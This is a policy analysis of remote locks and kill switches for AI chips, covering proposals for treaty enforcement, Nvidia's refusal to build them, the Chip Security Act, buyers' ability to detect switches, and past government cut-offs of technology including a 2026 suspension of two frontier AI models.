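A government would want to know, for example, that no other government had hidden a flaw in the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting each device with two security processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. They leave the technical details of combining the two for later work. They also propose that inspectors test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. At that rate, if someone slipped 1,000 doctored devices into production, the inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of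 picking at least one. They would be much less likely to catch a smaller number, though a few doctored devices would also be less useful to an attacker who wanted to train a large model.

### Enforcing a pause or a treaty

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes using licensing to enforce a pause in AI development by preventing training runs above an agreed amount of computation. It mentions 10^25 arithmetic operations as the kind of initial limit that regulators have discussed. Under its version of offline licensing, a national regulator or treaty body could refuse to renew any chip's allowance if it thought the risks were too high.

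This is the "pause button" in the paper's subtitle. It is attractive because governments could stop dangerous training after the chips had been sold. Al Ramiah and colleagues recognise that a developer could evade limits on individual chips by splitting a large training run into smaller pieces, so they would combine licensing with a chip registry, customer checks and inspections.

Al Ramiah and colleagues say little about sharing the keys. They explicitly mention several parties acting jointly only once, when discussing permission to unlock a finished AI model, not permission for chips to keep running. They also say they are not assuming that the technology, the institutions or the political will already exist. But it matters a great deal whether the licensing authority is a treaty body or a national regulator. If A's own regulator issues the licences for B's chips, A can use the pause mechanism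 to disable those chips unilaterally.

Even with a shared key, a lock might not make a treaty more stable. Aarne and Petrie test this with a simple model of two rival states that have agreed to limit AI development. They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1. If one state breaks it, the race starts again, and the state that moved first can expect a payoff of

*W* × (1 − *c*) × *p*

where *W* is the value of winning the race, *c* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *p* is the chance of winning after breaking the agreement first. Losing is worth nothing, and neither is a catastrophe. Each state does better to keep the agreement as long as the payoff is below 1.

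In their example, Aarne and Petrie set *W* at 1.5 and *c* at 10 per cent. A state would then keep the agreement unless it thought its chance of winning was above 74 per cent. If rivals could detect a breach quickly and respond, *p* would stay close to 50 per cent and cheating would be worth only about 0.68. These figures are assumptions, and the result is sensitive to them. If *W* were 2, the threshold would fall to 56 per cent.

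A lock could raise *p*, a cheating state's chance of winning, because a state that secretly learned to break it could race ahead while everyone else's chips were still restricted. If *p* rose to 80 per cent, cheating would be worth 1.08, which would make it the better choice. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable than one that relied on locks, as long as verification could deal with the dangers that motivated the agreement.

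Locks would still give governments time to react if a country openly left the agreement, because that country would first have to build or obtain unrestricted chips. Without locks, every country would already have such chips ready to use, so the agreement could collapse suddenly. The case for including locks in a treaty is therefore strongest if governments fear a sudden collapse more than the possibility that one of them will secretly break the lock.

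### Does supporting enforcement mean supporting a kill switch?

Someone can support disabling smuggled chips without supporting a shutdown of a rival's computing in a crisis. Enforcement targets chips that their owners had no right to obtain, whereas a crisis shutdown would also hit chips the rival had bought lawfully. Suppose 5 of State B's 40 locked units were smuggled. Enforcement would disable those 5 in peacetime, and a crisis shutdown would disable the other 35.

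The lock would also have to be harder to defeat in a crisis. CNAS distinguishes between users with little interest in defeating the lock, users who try to defeat it secretly and users who try to defeat it openly. Enforcement is worthwhile if the lock stops most smugglers, who usually have to hide what they are doing. In a crisis, the lock would have to withstand a government that could try to break it openly. A supporter of enforcement can therefore reasonably believe that a lock would be good enough to stop smuggling but useless as a weapon.

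But the two uses are much harder to separate once the lock exists. A key holder that can refuse to renew a smuggled chip's licence can usually refuse a lawful one too. CNAS presents this flexibility as an advantage because governments could install the mechanisms without using them immediately, then respond quickly to new threats. Al Ramiah and colleagues say an authority could deny renewal to chips that "fall under new export control regimes". A could therefore change its export rules during the blockade, declare that B's 35 lawful units no longer qualified, and describe the shutdown as enforcement.

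Supporters of chip locks who want to rule out A disabling B's chips need limits that A can't remove in an emergency. A law requiring A to renew every lawful owner's licence would help, but A's legislature could change it. Aarne and Petrie describe a region lock, which lets a chip run only if it is close enough to an authorised server. This would protect individual customers from abuse, since the server's owner could not single out particular chips, but it would not protect B as a country, because A could withdraw authorisation from every server near B's data centres.

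Shared keys could put a firmer limit on A's power to shut down B's chips. If any one of five governments, including A, could renew a licence, A could shut down B's lawful chips only if the other four also refused to renew. B could not be one of the five, because it would renew the licences of its smuggled chips as well. The other keys would have to go to governments that would refuse to license smuggled chips but would keep renewing licences for lawful ones, even under pressure from A. A single government that sided with B could keep the smuggled chips running.

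## The case against locks: Nvidia's refusal and the objections of buyers

Nvidia designs most of the chips that would need these locks, and in August 2025 it publicly refused to build the locks. At the time, Congress was considering a bill to track Nvidia's chips, and a Chinese regulator was accusing the company of having already fitted them with kill switches.

### How the dispute began in 2025

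Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House of Representatives on 15 May 2025 with Foster as co-leader, and Tom Cotton of Arkansas sponsored the Senate version, according to a summary by FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the Act. The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), suggested that if tracking made smuggling easier to detect, more partner countries might get larger shipments with fewer formalities. The Act left out Foster's separate idea of disabling unlicensed chips. Shortly before the bill was introduced, Foster had told Reuters that the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it.

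That summer China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a version of the H100 modified for the Chinese market. According to heise online's *Nvidia's response to China*, the regulator accused the company of building kill switches and extensive tracking into its accelerators. It attributed the kill-switch claim to unnamed "experts in the field of artificial intelligence". It may have had remarks like Foster's in mind, although Foster was talking about tracking.

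David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer, answered in August with a blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. In it he denies that the chips contain any of the three and promises that they never will. He also criticises the "pundits and policymakers" who want a law requiring kill switches. He was therefore assuring Beijing that no switch existed while urging Washington not to demand one. Both messages helped Nvidia to keep selling chips in China, which is a reason to test its arguments but doesn't make them wrong.

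### Testing Nvidia's arguments

Nvidia's main argument is that a hacker might find a way to use any switch that can stop a chip. If every chip has the same switch, a single break-in could stop them all. Good security relies on defence in depth, layering safeguards so that no single failure brings down the system. Nvidia points to Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in ordinary processors that governments and companies hurried to fix once researchers had found them. It thinks it would be perverse for a government to order a company to add a flaw.

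This argument is convincing against a stop command, which a thief with the key could send to every connected chip. It is weaker against chips that stop when a licence lapses, because a thief could use a stolen licence key only to keep chips running. Nvidia also already holds a key that would be dangerous if stolen, the one that signs its firmware, though owners would first have to install a malicious update.

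Petrie's embedded off-switch, which spreads thousands of security blocks across a chip, doesn't fully resolve Nvidia's objection. The blocks make it hard for an owner to remove the lock, but they don't protect the owner from a careless or hostile key holder.

Nvidia opens its post with a list of systems that use its processors, including hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. The list suggests that a kill switch would threaten lives, which would be true if Nvidia put the same lock in everything it sold. A lock only in data-centre accelerators would not disable a hospital's scanner, though it could still stop a cloud service that the hospital relied on.

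Nvidia cites the Clipper chip as a historical example. The National Security Agency, the US electronic spying agency, introduced this encryption device in 1993. The government kept copies of the decryption keys so that investigators could read users' communications, an arrangement called key escrow. Nvidia recalls that researchers found fundamental flaws in the system and that the government's access made users distrust it. The government eventually abandoned the project.

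Clipper is an imperfect parallel, since a government could have used it to eavesdrop secretly, while users would notice if their data centre were switched off. Its best-known flaw also helped users rather than eavesdroppers. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could keep the encryption and defeat the government's access. The chip checked the access data with a 16-bit code, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could get past it by trial and error. State B's engineers would look for a similar shortcut around a chip lock.

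Clipper is better evidence for Nvidia's argument about trust. Customers didn't want a product whose keys were held by a government, even though there is no public evidence that anyone ever stole those keys. Nvidia predicts that kill switches would similarly "fracture trust in U.S. technology". If Nvidia is right, a lock would partly defeat its own purpose. Suppose State B feared the lock and replaced 10 of its 40 locked units with its own chips. State A's companies would lose those sales, and A could disable a quarter less computing.

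Nvidia also rejects the comparison with phones that an owner can find or wipe remotely. It says those are optional software features that the user controls, whereas a kill switch in hardware would be permanent and outside the user's control, like a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. The choice between software and hardware matters less than Nvidia suggests, because a firmware lock is software and the owner still can't remove it. But Nvidia's distinction is sound on the more important question of who can turn the feature off. An owner who wipes a stolen phone is protecting their own property, while a foreign government that stops a chip is overriding the owner.

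Nvidia's post is least effective against disclosed locks. Nvidia says there is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, and CNAS, which proposed operating licences, also rejected secret backdoors. A seller could document the lock fully and write it into the contract. Nvidia would still object that the user had no control over the lock, but it could no longer call it a hidden flaw.

### What the Chip Security Act requires

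Nvidia's post doesn't mention a bill, and the Chip Security Act doesn't require a kill switch. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), proposed in June, would add a revised version of the Act to the annual defence bill. The revised Act would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced data-centre chip that goes abroad, meaning a reliable way to check whether anyone has diverted the chip to a forbidden destination. Commerce could choose on-site audits, attestations from an American company that keeps control of the chips, pings, or another equally effective method. It could also vary the rules by region and company.

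The amendment says that nothing in it "may be construed to direct the Secretary" of Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) This clause doesn't forbid such mechanisms, and supporters overstate it. *The Chip Security Act*, a publication by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation), says that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. Another clause leaves Commerce's enforcement powers under other laws unchanged.

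A kill switch would be hard to justify in the Act's first stage, because stopping a chip doesn't show where it is. The later stages leave more room for one. Commerce would have to consider improvements within two years of the Act becoming law, and then annually for three years. It could study any method it thought appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use" of chips, which could describe a licence lock fairly well. Commerce could then require the improved mechanisms on exports, perhaps four years after the Act became law. It would first have to weigh the costs and any new vulnerabilities, and explain why it wanted something that Congress had deliberately not asked for. That makes a lock unlikely under this Act, but the Act doesn't ban one, though Congress could have done so by adding a sentence.

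The tracking requirement has become looser. The version that a House committee approved in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, called for reliable checks "to the maximum extent practicable". The June version calls for them only as far as they are consistent with what Commerce's own study recommends. Rehman also objects that inspections need only be "periodic", because an owner who can predict a visit has time to hide the evidence. Commerce could waive the requirements if, among other conditions, it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness.

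The committee voted 42 to 0, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee and had not signalled support for the chip bills before, gave the consent on 3 December that allowed the Act to be added to the defence bill. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century, as Faisal notes, so the Act is likely to become law, though the final wording may differ from the June version.

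### The supporters' reply

The Action Fund argues that most of Nvidia's objections don't apply to location pings. The ping software could not slow or stop the chip, even if the chip were in a forbidden country, or reveal what it was computing. The Action Fund also distinguishes pings from the Clipper chip, because they need no new hardware, give no access to data and involve no secret government programme. Companies would hold the location data and alert the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

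It says a ping can place a chip within about 50 miles, or 80 kilometres. A signal in optical fibre covers that distance and back in 0.8 milliseconds, so the server would have to be close to the chip and other delays very small. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Either would be accurate enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China. Isolated data centres that can't answer pings could use inspections or attestations instead.

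The Action Fund is right that a location check can't disable a chip. Its claim that the chip's owner would control the software is less convincing, because a smuggler's customer is also an owner. If owners can turn the check off, that customer will, and investigators will learn only that a chip has stopped reporting. If owners can't turn it off, they no longer control the software in the sense meant in Nvidia's post.

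Buyers may also worry that tracking will lead to a lock, and Foster already plans to introduce a bill in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced chips.

### What Nvidia has done since

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Nvidia, AMD and Intel, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Its letter was about whether tracking would work, and it did not commit these companies to refusing a lock. Intel's On Demand scheme shows that a chip company may accept a lock in a commercial product, even though Nvidia rejects one as a government requirement.

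Foster gave a different account of the industry's views in November. Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which relays an interview in *MIT Technology Review*. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. The remark may reveal less than it seems to, since the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop".

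Eighteen days after that report, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence, software it had introduced in December 2025. The software estimates chips' locations from operating data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia said that customers would use the software for US government audits, and that it already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The company gave no starting date, according to Voltgrid News.

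On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that no company could stop smuggling alone. "The U.S. government sets policy, and NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully," Huang wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026). The statement describes Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect and prevent smuggling, but does not mention kill switches.

**Foster's account and Fleet Intelligence both concern tracking chips, not disabling them, so neither contradicts Nvidia's refusal to build a kill switch.** But the Fleet Intelligence requirement fits badly with the post's defence of optional software that works with "the user's knowledge and consent". A Malaysian neocloud can refuse to run the software only by losing its good standing with Nvidia, so its consent isn't fully voluntary. Customers know the software is there, so it isn't spyware, but it reports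 to a foreign government's auditors.

Tracking could also help a government cut off a rival's computing by other means. In the invented crisis, State B rents 20 units from data centres abroad. If those data centres ran tracking software, State A could find out more quickly which companies had the chips and press them to close B's accounts.

### Why buyers object

China's regulator objects that Nvidia has sold Chinese users chips that someone else may be able to track and turn off. Beijing also objects on trade grounds, and in July 2026 it condemned the plan to put the three chip bills in the US defence bill as a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). The two complaints are compatible, because a country can want a reliable supply of foreign chips and also want them without foreign controls.

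The regulator's accusation may have been sincere, even though it helps Chinese chip designers, who gain customers when buyers distrust Nvidia. The United States was already restricting what China could buy, and one of its legislators was publicly planning to stop unlicensed chips from starting. A Chinese official responsible for a state data centre would be negligent not to ask whether its chips had a kill switch. But the claims of the regulator's unnamed experts are not evidence that one exists.

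Buyers in friendly countries have less reason to fear a deliberate shutdown, but they would bear many of the same burdens. The June text of the Chip Security Act exempts chips in the United States but covers exports to allies, so a company in Germany might have to accept audits or pings that an identical company in Ohio would not. The text directs Commerce to offer some flexibility to countries whose privacy or data-localization laws conflict with the requirements. German customers already have questions about Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten* (Seyfferth, 2026) covers what data the software collects and what renters of the chips should clarify.

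A lock would give allies more to worry about than tracking does, and fear of kill switches has already been the subject of a US diplomatic cable. Suppose that each year there is a 1-in-200 chance that an error or a stolen key wrongly stops an ally's chips for a week. The expected loss is about 50 minutes of computing a year, probably less than is lost to ordinary breakdowns. But chips usually break one at a time, so their owner can move the work to others, while a failure of the lock could stop every chip in the country at once and leave nowhere to move it. The ally would run this risk to give A leverage over B, and would have no say in when A used it.

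Some buyers would accept a lock anyway if it let the United States sell chips more freely, as CNAS hoped. A data centre in Malaysia that can't get an export licence for ordinary chips might prefer locked ones to none, but a German company that can already buy ordinary chips freely would gain nothing from a lock.

A buyer that turned to Chinese chips would still depend on a foreign supplier. If it feared an American kill switch in Nvidia's chips, it would also have to ask whether Beijing could order Huawei to install one.

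### How far the refusal binds Nvidia

In its post, Nvidia says what it will and won't build, but the post does not bind the US government, and Huang has now told the Senate that Nvidia will comply with whatever policy the government sets. If Congress required a lock, Nvidia would presumably lobby against the law and then obey it. Its lobbying positions can also change. According to Faisal, Senator Jim Banks complained at the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting a bill of his that it now seemed to support, though Huang did not recall the comment.

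American courts have not settled how far the government can force a company to write software. In 2016 a federal magistrate ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone by writing new code. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, so no higher court ruled on the question. Nvidia would probably be in a weaker position than Apple, because it needs the government's permission to sell many of its products abroad. The Commerce Department already makes laboratory testing a condition of some sales to China, and could try to add a lock as a condition without ordering Nvidia to build one.

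Politicians may be inclined to try. Scott opened the hearing by asking whether such companies could handle sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

But Nvidia's refusal to build locks still matters in a crisis, because a government can't use a lock that nobody has built, and B's engineers would decline to install a last-minute firmware update. So if Nvidia is telling the truth, buyers can be quite confident in the chips they already own, though much less so in the chips they will buy in 2030.

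Nvidia might also be sincere but wrong, since an employee or an intelligence agency could have hidden a backdoor in its products without the company's leaders knowing.

### Whether a buyer could prove that there is no switch

A buyer who searches a chip for a kill switch and finds none has little proof that none exists. Suppose a chip works normally until it receives a secret 128-bit number. It would pass every ordinary test, and an engineer who tried a billion numbers a second would need about 10^22 years to try all of the roughly 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities.

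Engineers could look for the circuit instead, but it might be very small. One of Petrie's security blocks would use only about one in two million of an H100's transistors. To find it, engineers would have to strip the chip layer by layer, photograph it and compare the result with a trusted design, which Nvidia has good commercial reasons to keep secret. This would destroy the chip and would not reveal whether other chips contain the circuit.

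Some kinds of switch are much easier to rule out than others:

| What the buyer does | What this could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Runs chips offline at full speed for six months | A licence that lapses in less than six months | A stop command, or a longer licence |
| Sends the chip many different commands | A stop command with weak protection | A command that needs a secret key |
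| Reads the firmware's source code | A lock written openly into that version | A hidden circuit, or different code on the chip itself |
| Takes sample chips apart | An added circuit in those samples | A lock in firmware, or a circuit only in other chips |

The offline test is easy to run, and it can detect the kind of lock that researchers have developed furthest. If State B suspected that its chips ran on 30-day licences, it could disconnect a few dozen of them and wait two months. If they still ran at full speed, it could rule out that lock, at least until the next firmware update.

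It is hard to reassure a customer by letting it read the source code. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in England where specialists, supervised by British security officials, could examine its telecoms equipment. The centre's oversight board reported in 2019 that it could give only limited assurance, partly because the specialists could not confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. Britain was looking for accidental weaknesses as well as deliberate ones, and had years of cooperation from Huawei. China could expect less cooperation from Nvidia, since American export controls might stop the company from sharing the details.

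Nvidia could still make its denial easier to believe. It could publish its firmware source code so that outsiders could compile it and check that the result exactly matches the firmware on the chip. It could also let independent laboratories compare sample chips with the design files. Both steps would expose trade secrets, and the second would require a laboratory that both Nvidia and Beijing trusted.

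A worried buyer can protect itself without knowing whether its chips contain a remote off switch. It can keep its most important chips off outside networks, delay firmware updates until its engineers have studied them, and buy from more than one country. These precautions have drawbacks, since an isolated data centre can't serve the public and a chip without updates keeps its old security flaws. But they also protect the buyer if its supplier's government demands a switch later.

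## Would a government use it? What past cut-offs show

How far a buyer should go with these precautions depends on how likely a government with a switch is to use it. In June 2026, Washington cut foreigners off from two American AI models. Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, said afterwards that the United States held a real kill switch over essential technologies and was "more than willing to use it", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*.

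There is no direct evidence about AI chips, because nobody has shown that any contain a lock. The evidence comes from other products and is easy to overstate. Only an actual cut-off directly supports Grudler's claim, but people often lump cut-offs together with a supplier's ability to disable a product or a government's threat to do it.

| Case | Target | Method | Capability or use | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
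| Stolen farm machinery (2022) | Russian soldiers | Stop command | Use, by a private party | No reported end |
| ASML's machines in Taiwan (2024) | A possible Chinese occupier | Stop command | Capability | None |
| F-35 fighters (2025) | US allies | Alleged stop command | Disputed capability | None |
| Intelligence and satellite images (2025) | Ukraine | Withdrawal of service | Use | About a week |
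| Chip-design software (2025) | Companies in China | Withdrawal of service | Use | About five weeks |
| Anthropic's AI models (2026) | All foreign nationals | Withdrawal of service | Use | 18 days |
| Starshield speed limit (2026) | Ukraine's armed forces | Partial withdrawal of service | Use, but nobody agrees who ordered it | 10 days, then again from November |

None of these cut-offs worked by letting a licence lapse, which is the mechanism in the most detailed designs for chip locks, so there is no real precedent for using it as a weapon.

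### Switches that protect the owner

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could remotely disable its most advanced machines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's best chips. American officials had been asking what would happen to the machines if China invaded Taiwan. There has been no invasion, so the fact that nobody has used the switch is not evidence of whether anybody would. The report may still have had some deterrent effect, since China would gain less from seizing factories it expected to stop working.

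A remote switch of this kind has been used on stolen farm machinery. In 2022 Russian soldiers took 27 machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Some of the machines ended up in Chechnya, more than 700 miles away. A Ukrainian businessman told CNN that the thieves could not start the combine harvesters there because the machines had been locked remotely. The thieves were looking for consultants in Russia who could bypass the lock, and they could still sell the machines for parts. CNN's account doesn't suggest that any government ordered the shutdown.

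In both cases the lawful owner would want the machine to stop. A dealer doesn't object to disabling harvesters stolen from it, and TSMC's chairman said publicly in 2022 that an invasion would leave its factories unable to operate. The cases are therefore evidence that a government would disable smuggled chips, the purpose Congressman Foster had in mind, but only weak evidence that it would disable chips State B had paid for.

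### An aircraft that needs its supplier

The F-35, an American fighter that many US allies fly, raises the harder problem of a supplier's government acting against the owner. In March 2025, after the Trump administration suspended aid to Ukraine, European politicians asked whether it could also ground their F-35s. A spokesman for Hensoldt, a German defence company, told the newspaper *Bild* that a kill switch was more than a rumour. Nobody has published evidence of one, and the Pentagon's F-35 office said none existed. Defence officials in Belgium and Switzerland also denied that anyone could turn off their aircraft remotely.

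Even without a kill switch, the United States could do a lot of damage to another country's F-35 fleet. An F-35 depends on American spare parts, software and mission data files, which help the aircraft recognise enemy radars and missiles. A jet cut off from all three could still take off the next morning, but it would become less useful over the following months. Denying that a kill switch exists doesn't rule out this kind of withdrawal of service.

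In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey, an ally, from the F-35 programme for buying a Russian air-defence system, and it did not deliver the jets Turkey had ordered. This was a refusal to supply, like an export control, and Turkey kept the Russian system. In 2025 Portugal's defence minister said the country had to consider the unpredictability of American policy when choosing its next fighter. Rumours of a kill switch can evidently reduce buyers' goodwill towards a supplier even if no switch exists.

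### When Washington cut off Ukraine

In March 2025, the US government openly withdrew a digital service from a partner at war. As part of a suspension of aid to Ukraine, it stopped sharing intelligence, and an American agency suspended Ukraine's accounts on a service that supplies commercial satellite images. The government reversed these steps about a week later, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. Ukraine was also losing weapons deliveries, so it's hard to say how much the loss of data contributed to this concession.

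A few weeks earlier, in February 2025, Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting Ukraine off from Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, unless Ukraine agreed to a deal on minerals. Musk denied the report, and no general cut-off followed.

On 14 October 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in military communications, reported that drone terminals for Starshield, the military counterpart of Starlink, now worked only at speeds of up to 100 miles (161 kilometres) an hour. He said that Ukraine's forces had no warning and that the limit disrupted a number of missions, according to The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026). The limit made the service useless for jet-powered drones. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, pointed out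 in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Starlink restrictions won't affect Ukraine's ability to strike targets in Russia* that the limit could not affect long-range strikes inside Russia, because Ukraine has no access to Starlink or Starshield there.

Nobody has published an order, so who ordered what remains unknown. Musk first said that the US military and "ultimately POTUS" (the president) decided any limits on Starshield, according to New Vision's *Musk suggests US govt behind any slowdown in Ukraine's Starshield system* (2026). President Trump denied giving the order and doubted that Musk had, while cabinet members gave mixed accounts, according to Arhirova's *'It wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon'* (2026).

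Ukraine responded by lobbying the White House. On 24 October its defence ministry recorded stable connections at more than 400 kilometres an hour and credited direct talks "at the highest level" (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Ukraine's Ministry of Defence records the restoration of Starlink/Starshield speed*, 2026). Musk then changed the explanation, writing that SpaceX had "simply enforced our terms" to close a gap that Ukrainian troops were using for drone strikes (Zoria, *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning*, 2026). Less than three weeks later the limit was back (Zoria, *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links*, 2026).

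If Musk's first account is right, the US government restricted a partner's drones in wartime and then denied it, whereas if his second is right, a company did so without being told to. Ukraine's drones lost their connection in either case. If State B's chips were disabled, it might not know whether A's government or a chip company was responsible, and A's own ministers might give conflicting answers.

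### What the Commerce Department ordered in June 2026

The restriction on Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, is much better documented. On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, sent the company a letter about its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. This applied to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

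The letter cited an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic believed the immediate trigger was a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the demonstration the company reviewed found only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. The company had an interest in playing down the danger, but the government has not published evidence that would settle the matter.

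Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, including Americans, although Lutnick had not ordered it to. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Spencer Fane, the company had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones and only about 90 minutes to comply. Its older models stayed available.

On 26 June the government let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. The two models had been offline for 18 days.

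This is the best evidence for Grudler's view. The government acted suddenly and cut off allies along with rivals. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that the government had never publicly used this power on a particular frontier model before. But it wasn't trying to coerce a foreign state. Anthropic already refused to serve Chinese-controlled companies, so most of the foreigners who lost access lived in countries friendly to the United States. Washington treated their loss as a side effect. That won't do much to reassure allies who worry about kill switches, but it does make the case a poor guide to how the United States would behave towards a rival in a military crisis.

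The models also ran in data centres controlled by Anthropic or its business partners. The company could therefore cut off every user at once, and no customer could prevent this by disconnecting a cable. A government trying to disable chips inside State B would not have this advantage.

### Washington denies one switch and fears another

The strong foreign reaction led Secretary of State Marco Rubio to tell US diplomats, in a cable dated 16 July, to push back against talk of an American kill switch. "There is no government 'magic button,'" the cable said, according to ARY News' *Marco Rubio tells diplomats to play down talk* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. The cable argued that pausing narrow uses of a new technology, or testing it for 30 days before release, did not amount to a kill switch. It didn't mention Anthropic.

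The cable is right that officials in Washington could not turn the product off themselves. They sent a letter, and the company turned it off. But a customer in Berlin still lost access, and the Europeans were complaining about the power to make a company do this. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the US Bureau of Industry and Security, described that power openly when he told Congress that AI companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", as S&P Global (2026) reported the day after the date on the cable. He was talking about companies that don't follow the government's voluntary process for new models. His remark comes closer to a threat than anything in the cable, though it was directed at American companies, not foreign states.

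The cable also told diplomats how to sell American AI infrastructure to foreign governments: "They build it. It's yours." That is a fair description of a data centre full of today's Nvidia chips, if Nvidia's denials are true, but it would be hard to say of chips that need a new American licence every month. A government that made locks compulsory would lose one of its better sales arguments.

The US has continued its campaign to reassure foreigners. By the end of November, Rubio was directing diplomats to defend the Cloud Act, which lets US authorities obtain data that American technology companies hold overseas, according to Hindustan Times' *Rubio tells diplomats to defend law* (2026). The objection to the act is about data access rather than remote disabling, but both concerns come from customers who depend on companies that answer to the US government.

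Six weeks after the cable, the US government acted on the same fear, as a buyer of foreign equipment. On 26 August, President Trump signed an order banning the purchase or installation of foreign-made equipment for the bulk-power system, the high-voltage part of the electricity grid. Greig reports in *White House bans foreign-made equipment for power generation over cyber backdoor concerns* (2026) that the order cites possible backdoors through which foreign governments could reach the equipment remotely. The order covers transmission lines of 69,000 volts or more, substations, control rooms and power stations, as well as software and firmware that a foreign government could access or update.

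Officials have 120 days, until 24 December, to write the rules and decide which countries deserve particular scrutiny. They will also publish a list of approved equipment and suppliers. Agencies must find risky equipment already in the grid and plan how to isolate, monitor or replace it.

The White House did not respond when Greig asked what had prompted the order. The fear has some basis, as Reuters reported in 2025 that someone in China had disabled solar inverters in the United States and elsewhere the previous November, apparently because of a commercial dispute between two suppliers. (An inverter converts a solar panel's output into the kind of current the grid uses.) But the order rests on the possibility that a foreign government could use a switch in American grid equipment, and doesn't depend on proof that one ever has.

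China's internet regulator reasoned in much the same way about Nvidia's H20 chips. An American diplomat could consistently defend both the cable and the order on the grounds that American suppliers are more trustworthy than Chinese ones. But the diplomat can't easily tell a foreign government to wait for proof of a kill switch before it worries, because Washington did not wait for proof itself.

### Has anyone done this to a nuclear-armed rival?

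No government is publicly known to have remotely disabled a nuclear-armed rival's computing hardware. The closest recent case involves chip-design software. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department told the three main suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, that they needed licences to sell this software to China. It used the same kind of letter that it later sent to Anthropic. The United States and China were in a trade dispute at the time, and American officials were complaining that Beijing was holding up exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need.

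The department lifted the restrictions in early July, after China agreed to approve more rare-earth exports. Siemens said it had restored Chinese customers' full access to its software. The US government has therefore withdrawn a computing service from a nuclear-armed rival and used the withdrawal to bargain. It acted openly, during a trade dispute in which China also had strong leverage, and the restrictions lasted about five weeks. They did not affect chips already running in Chinese data centres.

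Western governments and companies went further after Russia, which also has nuclear weapons, invaded Ukraine in 2022. They ended sales and support for a wide range of technology, including business software and cloud services. But they were again withdrawing service, and there is no public sign that any Western government ordered a manufacturer to disable servers that Russians already owned.

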